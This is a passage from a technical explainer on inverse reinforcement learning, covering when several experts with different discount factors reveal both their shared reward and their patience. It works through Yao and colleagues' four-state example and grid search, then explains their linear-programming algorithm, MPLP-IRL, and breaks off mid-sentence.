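Adding x to both sides and squaring the first equation gives γ²y², which is y times what the second gives. The discount factor therefore drops out:

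(p + x)² = y(q + x)

The impatient expert has p = 1 and q = −1.1, and the middle expert has p = 3 and q = 0.5. That makes two equations in x and y:

(1 + x)² = y(x − 1.1)

(3 + x)² = y(x + 0.5)

Eliminating y leaves 6x² + x − 26 = 0, whose solutions are x = 2 and x ≈ −2.17. With x = 2, the equations give y = 10 and the correct discount factors. With x ≈ −2.17, y is about −0.42, and the discount factors would have to be 2.8 for the impatient expert and −2 for the middle one. Neither discount factor is possible, so only the true rewards and discount factors fit.

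This isn't a lucky choice of numbers. Call the two discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, with γ₂ the larger. The difference between the experts' values of q, divided by the difference between their values of p, equals γ₁ + γ₂. Here it is 1.6/2 = 0.8. Every solution must have this sum, and working through the algebra shows that the false solution always assigns the more patient expert a discount factor of

(γ₁ + γ₂)(γ₂ − 1)/(γ₂ − γ₁)

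This is negative whenever γ₂ is below 1. Two experts with different discount factors are therefore always enough to determine both rewards and both discount factors in this setting. A single expert gives only two equations for three unknowns, which is not enough.

It works because the discount factor appears as γ in one equation and as γ² in the other. When only γ appears, adjusting the rewards can undo the effect of replacing γ with aγ + b, but the same adjustment doesn't undo the change in γ².

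Economists estimate patience using related assumptions, called exclusion restrictions, but these assumptions don't always produce a single answer. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives an example in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit.

The method tolerates measurement errors reasonably well if the experts' discount factors differ enough. If the observer measures the middle expert's q as 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimates are 2.09 for x, 9.63 for y, and 0.32 and 0.53 for the discount factors. If the two experts' true discount factors were instead 0.3 and 0.32, an error of only 0.01 in the second expert's q would distort the estimates about as much, giving discount factors of 0.32 and 0.35.

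Many environments naturally offer the same reward at several delays. One of Yao and colleagues' test environments is a grid with a small reward in one corner and a large one in another. Their experts can start from any other square, so the observer sees them choose between the same two rewards from many distances.

### When each delay has its own reward

The result depends on the later reward being the same at both delays. If it may differ, say y after one step and z after two, the log-odds are γy − x and γ²z − x. For any positive number s, one can then make these replacements without changing either:

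- γ becomes γ/s, for every expert;
- y becomes sy;
- z becomes s²z.

Suppose the true values of y and z are both 10. With s = 2, the three discount factors become 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45, while y becomes 20 and z becomes 40. The middle expert's log-odds are still 0.25 × 20 − 2 = 3 and 0.0625 × 40 − 2 = 0.5. The observer can't tell whether the experts are more patient or the later rewards are larger.

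That is an improvement on seeing one delay. With these numbers, the observer learns that x is 2 and that the middle expert's discount factor is 5/3 of the impatient expert's. But the remaining ambiguity can still reverse a prediction. If the reward y comes one step later, the middle expert's true log-odds of waiting are 0.5, but in the account with s = 2 they are 0.0625 × 20 − 2 = −0.75.

For experts who always take the best action, the same ambiguity affects every environment in which each state can be reached at only one time step. A degree course with a fixed timetable is roughly like this: each exam comes once, on a set date. A reward that arrives t steps after the earliest possible reward has a weight of γᵗ. If we multiply that reward by sᵗ and divide the discount factor by s, the weighted reward is

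(γ/s)ᵗ · sᵗr = γᵗr

so every possible path through the environment keeps its total value. The best path stays the best, for every expert at once. The only restriction is that s must be larger than the largest discount factor, since otherwise some new discount factor would be 1 or more. A student who works hard for the final exam might be patient, or might simply care more about finals.

Entropy-regularised experts can reveal s if they make choices at different times. Suppose that, on reaching the corridor, the expert can either go on to the reward y or leave with nothing. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of going on are y, which is 10 in the true account and 20 in the account with s = 2. Discounting doesn't affect these log-odds, because both outcomes are now one move away. An expert who always takes the best action would go on in either case, so its choice wouldn't reveal s. Even with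 an entropy-regularised expert, the observer needs a lot of data, because an expert with log-odds of 10 leaves only about once in 22,000 visits. The method also requires these rare choices to follow the softmax formula exactly, which is a strong assumption to make about a person.

A fixed timetable also prevents the observer from recovering another part of the reward. If every path passes through exactly one state at each time step, adding the same amount to all the rewards at one step changes no decision, whatever the discount factors. Cao and colleagues use a similar shift to show that a reward can't be recovered when the environment moves through groups of states in a fixed cycle. They add a number c to the rewards in one group and subtract c/γ from those in the next. In the decision with the corridor, the observer can rule out such a shift only because they know that the corridor itself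 brings no reward.

### The feasible set in any environment

More generally, each list of discount factors, one per expert, has a set of rewards that reproduce the experts' behaviour. When the discount factors are unknown, the feasible set is the union of these sets over all possible lists.

For entropy-regularised experts, each of these sets is easy to compute. With the discount factors fixed, the equations that connect the reward, the value functions and the policies are linear. Yao and colleagues write them out for K experts who share a reward that depends only on the state reached. With n states and k actions, there is one equation for each expert, state and action, which makes Knk. The unknowns are the n rewards and n values for each expert, (K + 1)n in all. There are then three possibilities:

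- The equations contradict each other, so no reward fits. The observer can detect this by adding the observed log-probabilities to the matrix of coefficients as an extra column and checking whether its rank rises.
- The equations agree and have rank (K + 1)n − 1. Exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.
- The equations agree but have a lower rank, and a larger set of rewards fits.

In the decision with the corridor, the list of discount factors 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 allows only x = 2 and y = 10. The list 0.55, 0.65 and 0.85 allows only x = 10 and y = 20, and the list 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 allows no values of x and y.

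When the discount factors are also unknown, the equations are nonlinear because they multiply each discount factor by an unknown value function. The average of two solutions to the equations may therefore not be a solution. For example, averaging the true account and the rival one gives x = 6, y = 15 and discount factors of 0.425, 0.575 and 0.875, which produce log-odds of about 0.4, 2.6 and 7.1 instead of 1, 3 and 7. An algorithm therefore can't treat the feasible set as one connected block with flat sides, as it could if the discount factors were known.

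For experts who always take the best action, each fixed list gives linear inequalities instead of equations, and many rewards of different shapes can fit the same list.

Suppose an environment meets the rank condition that Rolland and colleagues found for two experts with the same dynamics. Then each pair of different discount factors is compatible with at most one reward of the form r(s, a), up to a constant. The only remaining uncertainty is which pairs are possible, and meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that any pair is ruled out.

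### Counting the unknowns

A rough way to judge how much remains open is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of observations. Take rewards of the form r(s, a) and a known temperature. Leaving out the undetectable constant, the reward has nk − 1 unknown numbers, and the K discount factors bring the total to

nk − 1 + K

The number of independent observations from the K policies is

Kn(k − 1)

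For an environment with four states:

| Experts | Actions | Unknowns | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

With two experts and two actions, the unknowns exceed the observations by one, however many states there are. Except in special cases, at least a one-dimensional family of solutions remains. The observer can change one expert's discount factor slightly, then adjust the other's and the reward so that both policies stay the same. By this count, adding a third action or a third expert is enough to eliminate the excess of unknowns.

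But the count gives only a lower bound on how much remains undetermined, because some observations may be redundant. This happens in the example with rooms A and B, where the experts had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and being in B gave a reward of 1 per step. Their log-odds of choosing B were 0.9 and 0.5. These log-odds would be the same if the discount factors were 0.8 and 0.4 and choosing B gave an extra immediate reward of 0.1, since 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

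Any other pair of different discount factors also works, with suitable rewards for choosing B and for being there. Two numbers are therefore free, although five unknowns and four observations suggest only one. This is because an expert chooses B with the same probability from either room, so watching them in the second room adds nothing. With three experts, there are six unknowns and six observations, but two numbers are still free. The two rooms pose the same problem as the corridor, with an immediate reward and a discounted one. They pass the rank test even though no number of experts is enough to solve this problem.

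Counting equations also does not show that variables no action can influence, such as the farmer's weather, hide part of the reward.

The count can be just as misleading when the reward depends only on the state reached. There are then only n − 1 + K unknowns. For a single expert with three actions, that is n unknowns against 2n observations, which suggests that one expert might reveal both the reward and the discount factor. Yao and colleagues give a construction that rules this out. Let γ* be the expert's true discount factor, r the true reward and V the true value function. For any other discount factor γ, define a new reward

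r′ = r + (γ* − γ)V

The expert's choices depend on the reward of the next state plus its discounted value, and this sum hasn't changed:

r′ + γV = r + γ*V − γV + γV = r + γ*V

So a single expert's behavior can be explained with any discount factor. Cao and colleagues' reward formula already implies this when the reward may depend on the action, and making the reward depend only on the state reached doesn't prevent it.

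With several experts, this construction usually fails. Each expert has a different value function and so would need a different correction to the reward, but they all share one reward. The construction still works in the decision with the corridor, because all three experts value being in the corridor at 10, however patient they are. Lowering every discount factor by 0.2 and giving a reward of 2 for entering the corridor leaves all their choices unchanged.

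## A four-state environment observed with two and with three experts

Yao and colleagues examined how much additional experts narrow down the possible rewards and discount factors. They used a small environment in which the best choice depends on how patient the expert is.

### The environment

The expert starts in state s0 and chooses among three actions. If an action fails, the expert stays in s0, earns nothing, and chooses again.

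| Action in s0 | Chance of success | Success leads to | Reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0.95 | s3 | 10 |
| a1 | 0.9 | s1 | 6 |
| a2 | 0.6 | s2 | 7 |

From s1 and s2, every action leads to s3 on the next step, which again gives a reward of 10. State s3 is absorbing, so the expert never leaves it. An impatient expert therefore goes straight to s3, while a more patient one first collects a reward by going through s1 or s2. The detour through s2 gives 1 more than the one through s1, but the expert may need several attempts to reach s2.

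For an expert who always takes the best action, Yao and colleagues calculate the value of committing to each action in s0:

- a0: 0.95 × 10 / (1 − 0.05γ)
- a1: 0.9 × (6 + 10γ) / (1 − 0.1γ)
- a2: 0.6 × (7 + 10γ) / (1 − 0.4γ)

The denominators account for repeated attempts. Action a0 has the highest value when γ is below about 0.432, a1 from there to about 0.876, and a2 above that. Yao and colleagues gave their entropy-regularised experts discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, one from each range.

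### Testing a guess about the discount factors

Proposition 2 of Yao and colleagues says what happens when an observer guesses a discount factor for every expert and then looks for a reward that fits. For expert k and action a, the softmax model requires

T_a r − (I − γ_k T_a) V_k = λ log π_k(a | ·)

where r lists the four rewards, V_k lists the expert's values for the four states, and the right side lists the logarithms of the probabilities of taking action a in each state. Stacking these equations for all actions and experts gives one linear system, Φx = b. The vector x holds the unknown rewards and values. The matrix Φ depends on the dynamics and the guessed discount factors, and b depends on the observed policies. With two experts there are 24 equations in 12 unknowns, and with three there are 36 equations in 16 unknowns.

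For any fixed list of discount factors, either no reward fits, exactly one fits up to a constant, or many fit. Exactly one fits up to a constant when the equations are consistent and the rank of Φ is one less than the number of unknowns.

An observer who finds exactly one reward has found only the one that corresponds to the guessed discount factors, and might mistake it for the true reward.

### Two experts

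With two experts, Yao and colleagues tried every pair of discount factors between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Every pair of different discount factors gave a solvable system of rank 11, which determines the reward up to a constant. Pairs of equal discount factors gave no solution, since two experts with the same reward and discount factor would behave identically.

The unique rewards can be very different from one another. Suppose that the temperature is 1 and the true discount factors are 0.3 and 0.5. Solving the system for several guesses, and choosing the constant so that s3 always has its true reward of 10, gives:

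| Guessed discount factors | Reward for s0 | Reward for s1 | Reward for s2 | Reward for s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.5 (true) | 0 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | −0.3 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 16.3 | 5.1 | −2.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 63.2 | 2.4 | −30.6 | 10 |

Underestimating both discount factors by 0.1 does almost no harm here. Doubling the gap between them makes staying in s0 look better than anything else, and reversing their order makes it look far better still.

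Yao and colleagues used a generalisation error to measure the value lost by optimising for the learned reward instead of the true one. They generated 100 environments with random success probabilities in s0 and random discount factors. In each environment, they computed the best policies for the learned and true rewards, then compared the two policies' values under the true reward. The error is the difference between these values divided by the value of the better policy, averaged over the 100 environments. An error of 0.5 means that, on average, half of the achievable value is lost.

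Such a loss can arise when a0 and a1 always succeed, a2 succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, γ is 0.5, and the expert collects the reward for s3 at every step after reaching it. Under the true reward, a0 is worth 20 and a2 only about 3.1. But an agent trained on the reward from the third row of the table chooses a2, because that reward gives it 16.3 every time it fails to leave s0. The agent therefore loses about 85 per cent of the achievable value.

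About 40 per cent of the rewards that Yao and colleagues found with two experts had a generalisation error above 0.5. Every reward they found in this case reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly, so an observer could not have identified those with high error by checking how well they fit the behaviour.

The 40 per cent figure gives equal weight to every pair on the grid, and half of those pairs treat the more patient expert as the less patient one. An observer who knows which expert is more patient would avoid that half, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an informed guess would go wrong. It also depends on the test environments, which differ in how often the agent fails to leave s0, so a false reward for staying there can do a lot of damage.

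### Three experts

Yao and colleagues then added the third expert and searched the same grid of discount factors in three dimensions, about a million combinations. This time only the true combination passed. They got the same result in their other two environments, the gridworld with a small and a large reward in different corners and a gridworld in which the quickest way to the reward runs along a cliff.

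They attribute this to each additional expert adding more equations than unknowns, which leaves few guesses that can satisfy every equation. They conclude that with enough experts, both the reward and the discount factors become identifiable.

The experiment shows only that no other point on the grid passes an exact test. The discount factors can take any value between 0 and 1, but the points tested are 0.01 apart. If the solutions form a curve or a surface in the cube of possible discount factors, it can pass between the grid points without touching any of them.

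The search finds the true discount factors because Yao and colleagues chose them from the grid. If the middle expert's discount factor had been 0.505, which is not on the grid, the search would almost certainly have found nothing. So the search can't show whether a solution is isolated or belongs to a continuous family.

### The reward for waiting

The toy environment's equations are simple enough to check for such a family by hand. As Φ is written, each row of a transition matrix sums to one, so s3 must lead back to itself and the expert collects the reward for s3 at every step from then on. The rank of 11 that Yao and colleagues report for two experts is also consistent with s3 leading back to itself. If the process ended at s3, the rank would be 12, because adding a constant to every reward would make staying in s0 more attractive and so change the experts' behaviour.

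With a looping s3, all three actions have the same effect in s1, s2 and s3, and these states all have the same value. Since adding a constant to every reward leaves the choices unchanged, we can pick the constant that makes this value zero for every expert at once. At a temperature of 1, this means subtracting about 11.1 from each reward. Let W_k be what another turn in s0 is worth to expert k:

W_k = r(s0) + γ_k V_k(s0)

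The Q-values in s0 are then

- a0: 0.95 r(s3) + 0.05 W_k
- a1: 0.9 r(s1) + 0.1 W_k
- a2: 0.6 r(s2) + 0.4 W_k

The waiting reward r(s0) and the discount factor affect the expert's choices only through W_k. We can therefore add any number e to r(s0) and compensate by changing each expert's discount factor to

γ_k − e / V_k(s0)

Substituting both changes into the formula for W_k gives

r(s0) + e + (γ_k − e / V_k(s0)) · V_k(s0) = r(s0) + γ_k V_k(s0)

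so W_k is unchanged. The three Q-values therefore stay the same, as do V_k(s0), which depends only on them, and the policy. This works for any number of experts, because each one has a discount factor of their own to adjust.

For the experts with discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, the values of s0 on this scale are about −1.602, −1.620 and −1.659. If we lower the waiting reward by 0.3, the impatient expert's discount factor becomes 0.3 − 0.3/1.602, or about 0.113, and the other two factors become about 0.315 and 0.769. All three experts still behave exactly as before.

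This trade-off alone causes little error in the reward. Because all three discount factors must stay between 0 and 1, the waiting reward stays between about −0.48 and 0.08 on the original scale, where its true value is 0. The errors in the discount factors can be much larger.

There is a second trade-off, however, and it has no such limit. For any positive number d, make these replacements:

- r(s0) becomes r(s0) − 18d;
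- r(s1) becomes r(s1) + d;
- r(s2) becomes r(s2) + 10.5d;
- γ_k becomes γ_k V_k(s0) / (V_k(s0) − 0.9d), for every expert.

To check them, suppose that the value of s0 falls by 0.9d. The product of the new discount factor and the new value is then the same as before, so W_k falls by exactly 18d. The three Q-values change by

- a0: −0.05 × 18d = −0.9d
- a1: 0.9d − 0.1 × 18d = −0.9d
- a2: 0.6 × 10.5d − 0.4 × 18d = −0.9d

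All three fall by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. The value of s0 then falls by 0.9d, as we supposed. Because V_k(s0) is negative, the new discount factors are smaller than the old ones but never negative, so we can make d as large as we like.

The table shows one example of each trade-off on the original scale of rewards:

| Account | Rewards for s0, s1, s2, s3 | Discount factors |
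|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 6, 7, 10 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 |
| e = −0.3 | −0.3, 6, 7, 10 | 0.113, 0.315, 0.769 |
| d = 1 | −18, 7, 17.5, 10 | 0.192, 0.321, 0.616 |

The last account makes s2 the most rewarding state to enter, but s3 is actually the most rewarding. If all three actions became equally reliable, an agent trained on this reward would choose a2 instead of a0.

The two trade-offs also explain the results with two experts. An observer can adjust two numbers, e and d, to match two discount factors. If d can be negative, some choice of e and d matches any pair of different discount factors, which is why every such pair on the grid had a solution. With three experts, two numbers can't match every combination of three discount factors, so almost all guesses fail, although the guesses that pass still form a surface.

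This surface can come very close to a grid point. If the observer guesses 0.2 and 0.4 for the first two experts, the reward in the earlier table (about −0.3, 6.0, 7.1 and 10) fits both of them. It also fits the third expert exactly if their discount factor is about 0.85007. An exact rank test rejects the grid point 0.2, 0.4 and 0.85, but the third expert's predicted log-odds there are wrong by less than 0.0001. No realistic amount of data would reveal an error that small.

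Counting equations is misleading here because most of them add no new information. A new expert adds 12 equations, but nine of them concern s1, s2 and s3, where the choice of action makes no difference. In s0, the observer measures the log-odds of a1 against a0 and of a2 against a0. By the Q-values above, the first contains 0.05 W_k and the second 0.35 W_k, so the second always changes seven times as much as the first from one expert to the next. After the first expert, each new one therefore adds one independent observation and one unknown discount factor, as in the decision with the corridor.

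Yao and colleagues' maximum entropy algorithm also failed to learn the waiting reward correctly in this environment. The trade-offs may partly explain the error, though an algorithm can make it for other reasons.

### If the final reward counts only once

The looping version differs slightly from the environment that Yao and colleagues describe, because their value formulas include the reward of 10 once and no rewards after it. Making s3 loop removes any reason to take a detour. Action a0 has the best chance of success and the largest immediate reward, and all three actions lead to the same stream of later rewards. At a temperature of 1, all three experts take a0 about 98 per cent of the time.

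If the process ends at s3, the experts behave much more as intended. The impatient expert takes a0 about 67 per cent of the time, the middle expert a1 about 62 per cent, and the patient expert a2 about 66 per cent. The two log-odds no longer vary together, so the observer learns more from each expert.

Three experts still aren't enough. Adding a constant to every reward now changes behaviour, so all four rewards are unknown, along with three discount factors. That makes seven unknowns and only six observed log-odds. The equations have a continuous family of solutions, in which each discount factor changes to

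γ + t(γ − 1.624)

where t is the same for all three experts and can be anything from about −0.07 to 0.23. Each t comes with its own set of rewards, and t = 0 is the true account.

With t = 0.1, the discount factors are about 0.168, 0.388 and 0.883, and the rewards for s0 to s3 are about 16.59, 5.73, −1.84 and 8.99. For the middle expert, the two accounts compare as follows, including the entropy bonuses:

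| Quantity | True account | Account with t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of s0 | 11.45 | 11.25 |
| Another turn in s0 | 0 + 0.5 × 11.45 = 5.73 | 16.59 + 0.388 × 11.25 = 20.95 |
| Q-value of a0 | 9.79 | 9.59 |
| Q-value of a1 | 10.97 | 10.77 |
| Q-value of a2 | 9.82 | 9.62 |

All three Q-values are lower by 0.20, so the middle expert chooses each action with the same probability as before. Substitution shows that this also holds for the other two experts. Yet one account has no reward for staying in s0, while the other has a reward of 16.59, larger than that of any other state.

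The solutions form a straight line in the cube of discount factors, and the true solution is the only one on a grid with steps of 0.01. Any other solution on the grid would need t to be a nonzero multiple of 0.2. The only such value in the allowed range is 0.2, which gives the impatient expert a discount factor of about 0.035, and that is not on the grid. A grid search of this version would therefore find only the true discount factors, the same result Yao and colleagues report, although infinitely many other solutions exist.

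In this version, however, a fourth expert can settle the matter, which supports the view that more experts help. The rival accounts exist only because the three experts' discount factors and true values of s0 all satisfy one equation of the form

γV = p + qγ + mV

We can generally choose the three numbers p, q and m to fit three experts, but usually not a fourth as well. Here, under the equation, an expert with γ = 0 would value s0 at about 8.60, but the true value is about 9.52. Adding this expert leaves only the true rewards and discount factors as an explanation.

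So if the process ends at the final state, s3, four experts can be enough to solve the problem, but if s3 loops, no number is enough.

These calculations apply only to this environment. The choice of action matters in only one of its states, so the observer sees only one decision from each expert. In the other two environments, the experts choose in many states at different distances from the rewards. That may well be enough to identify both the reward and the discount factors, but the grid search can't confirm it. Yao and colleagues leave the question of when the reward is identifiable to future work.

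### A stronger test

A better experiment would let the discount factors vary continuously. For each guess at the discount factors, one can find the reward that comes closest to satisfying the equations and record the remaining error. An algorithm can start from many random guesses and adjust the discount factors to reduce this error. If the true solution is the only one, every search that brings the error to zero should end there. In the toy environment with three experts, different searches would end at different points on the surface or the line.

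Measuring the size of the error also avoids sensitivity to small errors. Rolland and colleagues added a safety margin to their rank test because of this sensitivity. Slightly wrong discount factors cause the same problem, as the grid point at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.85 shows.

A second check needs no search. Starting from the true rewards and discount factors, the observer builds a matrix of how each log-odds responds to a small change in each of them. If the matrix's rank equals the number of unknowns, not counting any undetectable constant, no other solutions are close to the true one. The toy environment fails this check with three experts. The looping version has six unknowns but only rank 4, and the version that ends at s3 has seven unknowns but can't exceed rank 6. The matrix also shows which combined changes to the rewards and discount factors leave the log-odds unchanged, to first order.

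Passing the second check would not rule out a separate solution far away, so the check would need to be run alongside the continuous search. Both should also be repeated with several sets of true discount factors, including some that aren't round numbers.

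## A linear programming algorithm for experts who always take the best action

When an expert always takes the best action, the observer learns only that the chosen action in each state is worth at least as much as every other. Many rewards usually satisfy these inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere, so an algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Yao and colleagues adapted the rule from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which deals with a single expert whose discount factor is known.

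### One expert with a known discount factor

Ng and Russell turned the choice of a reward into a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Computers can solve these exactly and quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

The method works because the gaps between Q-values depend linearly on the reward once the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor are fixed. Let u(s) be what it is worth to arrive in state s, meaning the reward there plus the discounted value of carrying on. Let T_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert follows their own policy. Then u = r + γT_π u, which gives

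u = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ r

The lead of the expert's action over another action a in state s is

Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) = Σ [ T(s′ | s, π(s)) − T(s′ | s, a) ] · u(s′), summed over all next states s′

If we double the reward, every lead doubles, and if we add two rewards together, their leads add up too. Both facts matter later.

The programme looks for the reward that maximises

Σ min [ Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) ] − β Σ |r(s)|

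where both sums run over the states and the minimum runs over the actions that the expert doesn't take. There are two restrictions:

- no lead may be negative, so the expert's policy must be optimal;
- every reward must lie between −r_max and r_max, a bound that the observer chooses.

The first sum adds up the expert's lead over the next best action in each state. Ng and Russell offer this as a heuristic. Among the rewards that fit, they prefer one under which the expert's policy stands out clearly from the alternatives. The second sum is a sparsity penalty, which charges β for each unit of reward and so favours rewards that are zero in most states. (The papers call this weight λ, the letter used here for the temperature.)

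Without the bound, the observer could improve any useful reward by doubling it. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that the bound's value doesn't affect which states receive a reward, so any positive number will do. The size of the learned rewards therefore carries no information.

Zhu and colleagues derive a threshold for the sparsity weight β above which the programme returns a reward of zero everywhere. They recommend a value just below the threshold, which gives the simplest nonzero reward.

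The four-state environment shows how this works. Take the expert with γ = 0.5, who chooses a1, and set the bound at 10. As in Yao and colleagues' value formulas, the process ends at s3. Solving the programme for three sparsity weights gives:

| Sparsity weight β | Reward for s0 | Reward for s1 | Reward for s2 | Reward for s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
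| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True rewards | 0 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The threshold is about 0.76. Just below it, the programme puts all the reward on s1, the state the expert tries to reach. This explains the expert's behaviour perfectly but gives nothing to s3, which has the largest true reward. With a smaller weight, the programme also adds a penalty for s2, although the true reward of s2 is higher than that of s1.

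The programme has very little data when one expert chooses in one state, and it can do much better in larger environments. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16 × 16 gridworld, giving it the optimal policy for every square. The learned reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, on a scale where proportional rewards score 1 and a random reward scores around 0. The best policy under the learned reward matched the expert's on 94 per cent of the squares. The restrictions allow ties between actions, which may explain the mismatches on the other squares. Solving the programme took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor.

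### Why exact discount factors are out of reach

Observing a deterministic policy can narrow an unknown discount factor γ only to a range. For the true rewards of the four-state environment, the boundaries between these ranges are at about 0.432 and 0.876, and the expert behaves the same way throughout each range. With γ = 0.5, the three actions are worth about 9.7, 10.4 and 9.0. With γ = 0.8, they are worth about 9.9, 13.7 and 13.2. Experts with these two discount factors both always take a1, so no number of observations could show that one is more patient than the other.

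The observer doesn't know these ranges either, because they depend on the reward. If s1 were worth more, an expert would need less patience to prefer the detour through it, and the range for a1 would begin lower.

### Adding up the experts' leads

The obvious way to handle several experts is to give each one an unknown discount factor, add up the leads over all experts and states, and maximise the total over both the reward and the discount factors. Yao and colleagues tried this in the four-state environment with three experts, who take a0, a1 and a2. The method returned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, and a reward of 10 for s3 and 0 for every other state.

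With a discount factor of 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward. If only s3 carries a reward, an expert with γ = 1 will eventually collect 10 whichever action they choose, so all three actions are worth 10. Every policy is therefore optimal, including those of the second and third experts. For the first expert, with γ = 0, the gap between actions is large, since a0 is worth 9.5 and the others are worth 0.

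A sum can't tell a large lead for one expert from moderate leads for all three. The comparison with the true reward, using the discount factors that suit it best, is:

| Rewards for s0, s1, s2, s3 | Discount factors | Leads of the three experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 1, 1 | 9.5, 0, 0 | 9.5 |
| 0, 6, 7, 10 (true) | 0, 0.54, 1 | 4.1, 1.1, 0.9 | 6.1 |

The sparsity penalty widens the difference, because the true rewards add up to 23 and the rival's to only 10.

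The result does not explain why the second and third experts behave differently. It gives them the same reward and discount factor, so their policies can both be optimal only if the two are tied in every state. The reward also generalises poorly, with an average error of 0.213 and a standard deviation of 0.218. An agent trained on it has no reason to visit s1 or s2. In the original environment with γ = 0.95, the agent takes a0 and collects about 10.0 under the true reward, when a2 would have yielded about 16.0, a loss of 38 per cent.

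### Finding where the experts can be told apart

Yao and colleagues' own algorithm, MPLP-IRL (multi-planning-horizon linear programming IRL), rules out such ties by assumption. For any two experts with different policies, there must be a state where the first expert's action is strictly better for that expert than the second's.

In the four-state environment, this assumption is mild because it fails only if an expert's discount factor falls exactly on a point where two actions are equally good. But it's hard to include in an optimisation problem, because a strict inequality may leave no best solution, just as there is no largest number below 1. Requiring the best action to lead by at least some fixed amount in every state would not work either. In s1, s2 and s3 all the actions have the same effect, so the lead is zero whatever the reward.

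The algorithm therefore has to find out which leads can be positive before it tries to make them large. It does so with an auxiliary linear programme, which it solves for one proposed list of discount factors at a time. For every expert k, state s and rejected action a, the programme has a slack variable z_k(s, a), which makes up any shortfall when a lead is below 1. It minimises the sum of all the slack variables, subject to

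- lead + z_k(s, a) ≥ 1,
- lead ≥ 0,
- z_k(s, a) ≥ 0.

If a lead is 1 or more, its slack can be zero. If a lead is zero under every reward that fits, its slack has to be 1. A lead of 0.3 needs a slack of 0.7, but the programme puts no bound on the reward, so multiplying every reward by 4 raises that lead to 1.2 and removes its slack, while the zero leads stay at zero. At the optimum, every slack variable is therefore either 0 or 1, and their sum is the number of leads that can't be positive. For the same reason, any positive number could replace the 1 in the first inequality.

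This finds all the leads that can be positive for these discount factors. If one reward makes some leads positive, another makes others positive, and neither makes any lead negative, then the sum of the two rewards makes all of those leads positive, because each lead under the summed reward is the sum of that lead under the two rewards.

The four-state environment has 24 slack variables because each of the three experts rejects two actions in every state. The 18 in s1, s2 and s3 always equal 1. With discount factors of 0, 0.35 and 1, the six in s0 can all be zero, so the minimum sum is 18. With discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, the minimum sum is 20, because the second and third experts have the same discount factor, but the second needs a1 to be at least as good as a2 and the third needs the reverse. The two actions must therefore be equally good for both experts.

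Theorem 1 of Yao and colleagues turns this into a test. A reward that satisfies the assumption exists if, for every pair of experts i and j, there is a state where expert i has zero slack against the action expert j takes. Otherwise the algorithm rejects the proposed discount factors. The list 0, 1, 1 fails the test, so the algorithm rejects the solution that the simple sum produced.

### Making the smallest lead as large as possible

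For a list of discount factors that passes, let Ω_k be the set of states and rejected actions for which expert k's slack is zero. A second linear programme then finds the reward that maximises

min [ Q_k(s, π_k(s)) − Q_k(s, a) ] − β Σ |r(s)|

where the minimum runs over all experts and over every pair (s, a) in Ω_k, and Q_k is calculated with expert k's proposed discount factor. As before, no lead may be negative, including those outside Ω_k, and every reward must lie within the bound.

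A minimum isn't linear, but a standard device deals with that. Add one more unknown, t, require every lead in the sets Ω_k to be at least t, and maximise t minus the penalty. (Absolute values in the penalty can be replaced in much the same way.)

With a minimum instead of a sum, a large lead for the first expert can't make up for ties among the others. The sets Ω_k are needed to keep states where the actions make no difference, such as s1, out of the minimum. If s1 were included, the minimum would always be zero, leaving only the penalty in the objective, and the programme would return a reward of zero everywhere.

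Yao and colleagues report the following solution for the four-state environment. The rewards for s0 to s3 are 0, 8.83, 10 and 10, and the discount factors are about 0, 0.35 and 1. The Q-values in s0 show that it fits:

| Expert | Learned discount factor | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a0 | 0 | **9.50** | 7.95 | 6.00 |
| Takes a1 | 0.35 | 9.70 | **11.50** | 9.71 |
| Takes a2 | 1 | 10.50 | 18.95 | **20.00** |

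The smallest lead is about 1.05, for the third expert's a2 over a1. Under the true reward, the same lead can't exceed 0.9 for any discount factor. So with a small enough sparsity penalty, this false reward scores higher on the objective than the true one. The error comes from the rule for choosing a reward, so better data or a better search wouldn't help.

The published solution also seems not quite the best by its own standard. With the discount factors and other rewards unchanged, lowering the reward for s1 to about 8.4 would raise the smallest lead to about 1.4 and reduce the penalty. An implementation detail may explain the difference.

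The learned reward for s3 matches the true value of 10 exactly, but only because the bound on rewards was presumably also 10. The objective grows in proportion to the reward, so any nonzero solution has some reward at the bound.

### Searching over the discount factors

The steps so far take a proposed list of discount factors as given. The outer part of the algorithm searches for the list with the highest score, which is the optimal value of the second linear programme. This part is harder because the discount factors enter through the inverse of I − γT_π, which isn't linear in γ. The score can have several local maxima, so a local search from one starting point may miss the highest.

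One option is to try every list on a grid with steps of 0.01. That means about a million lists for three experts and about a hundred million for four. At the speed that Zhu and colleagues measured for one expert on a 16 × 16 grid, solving a million linear programmes would take 19 days.

Yao and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation instead, a method for maximising functions that are expensive to evaluate. It goes like this:

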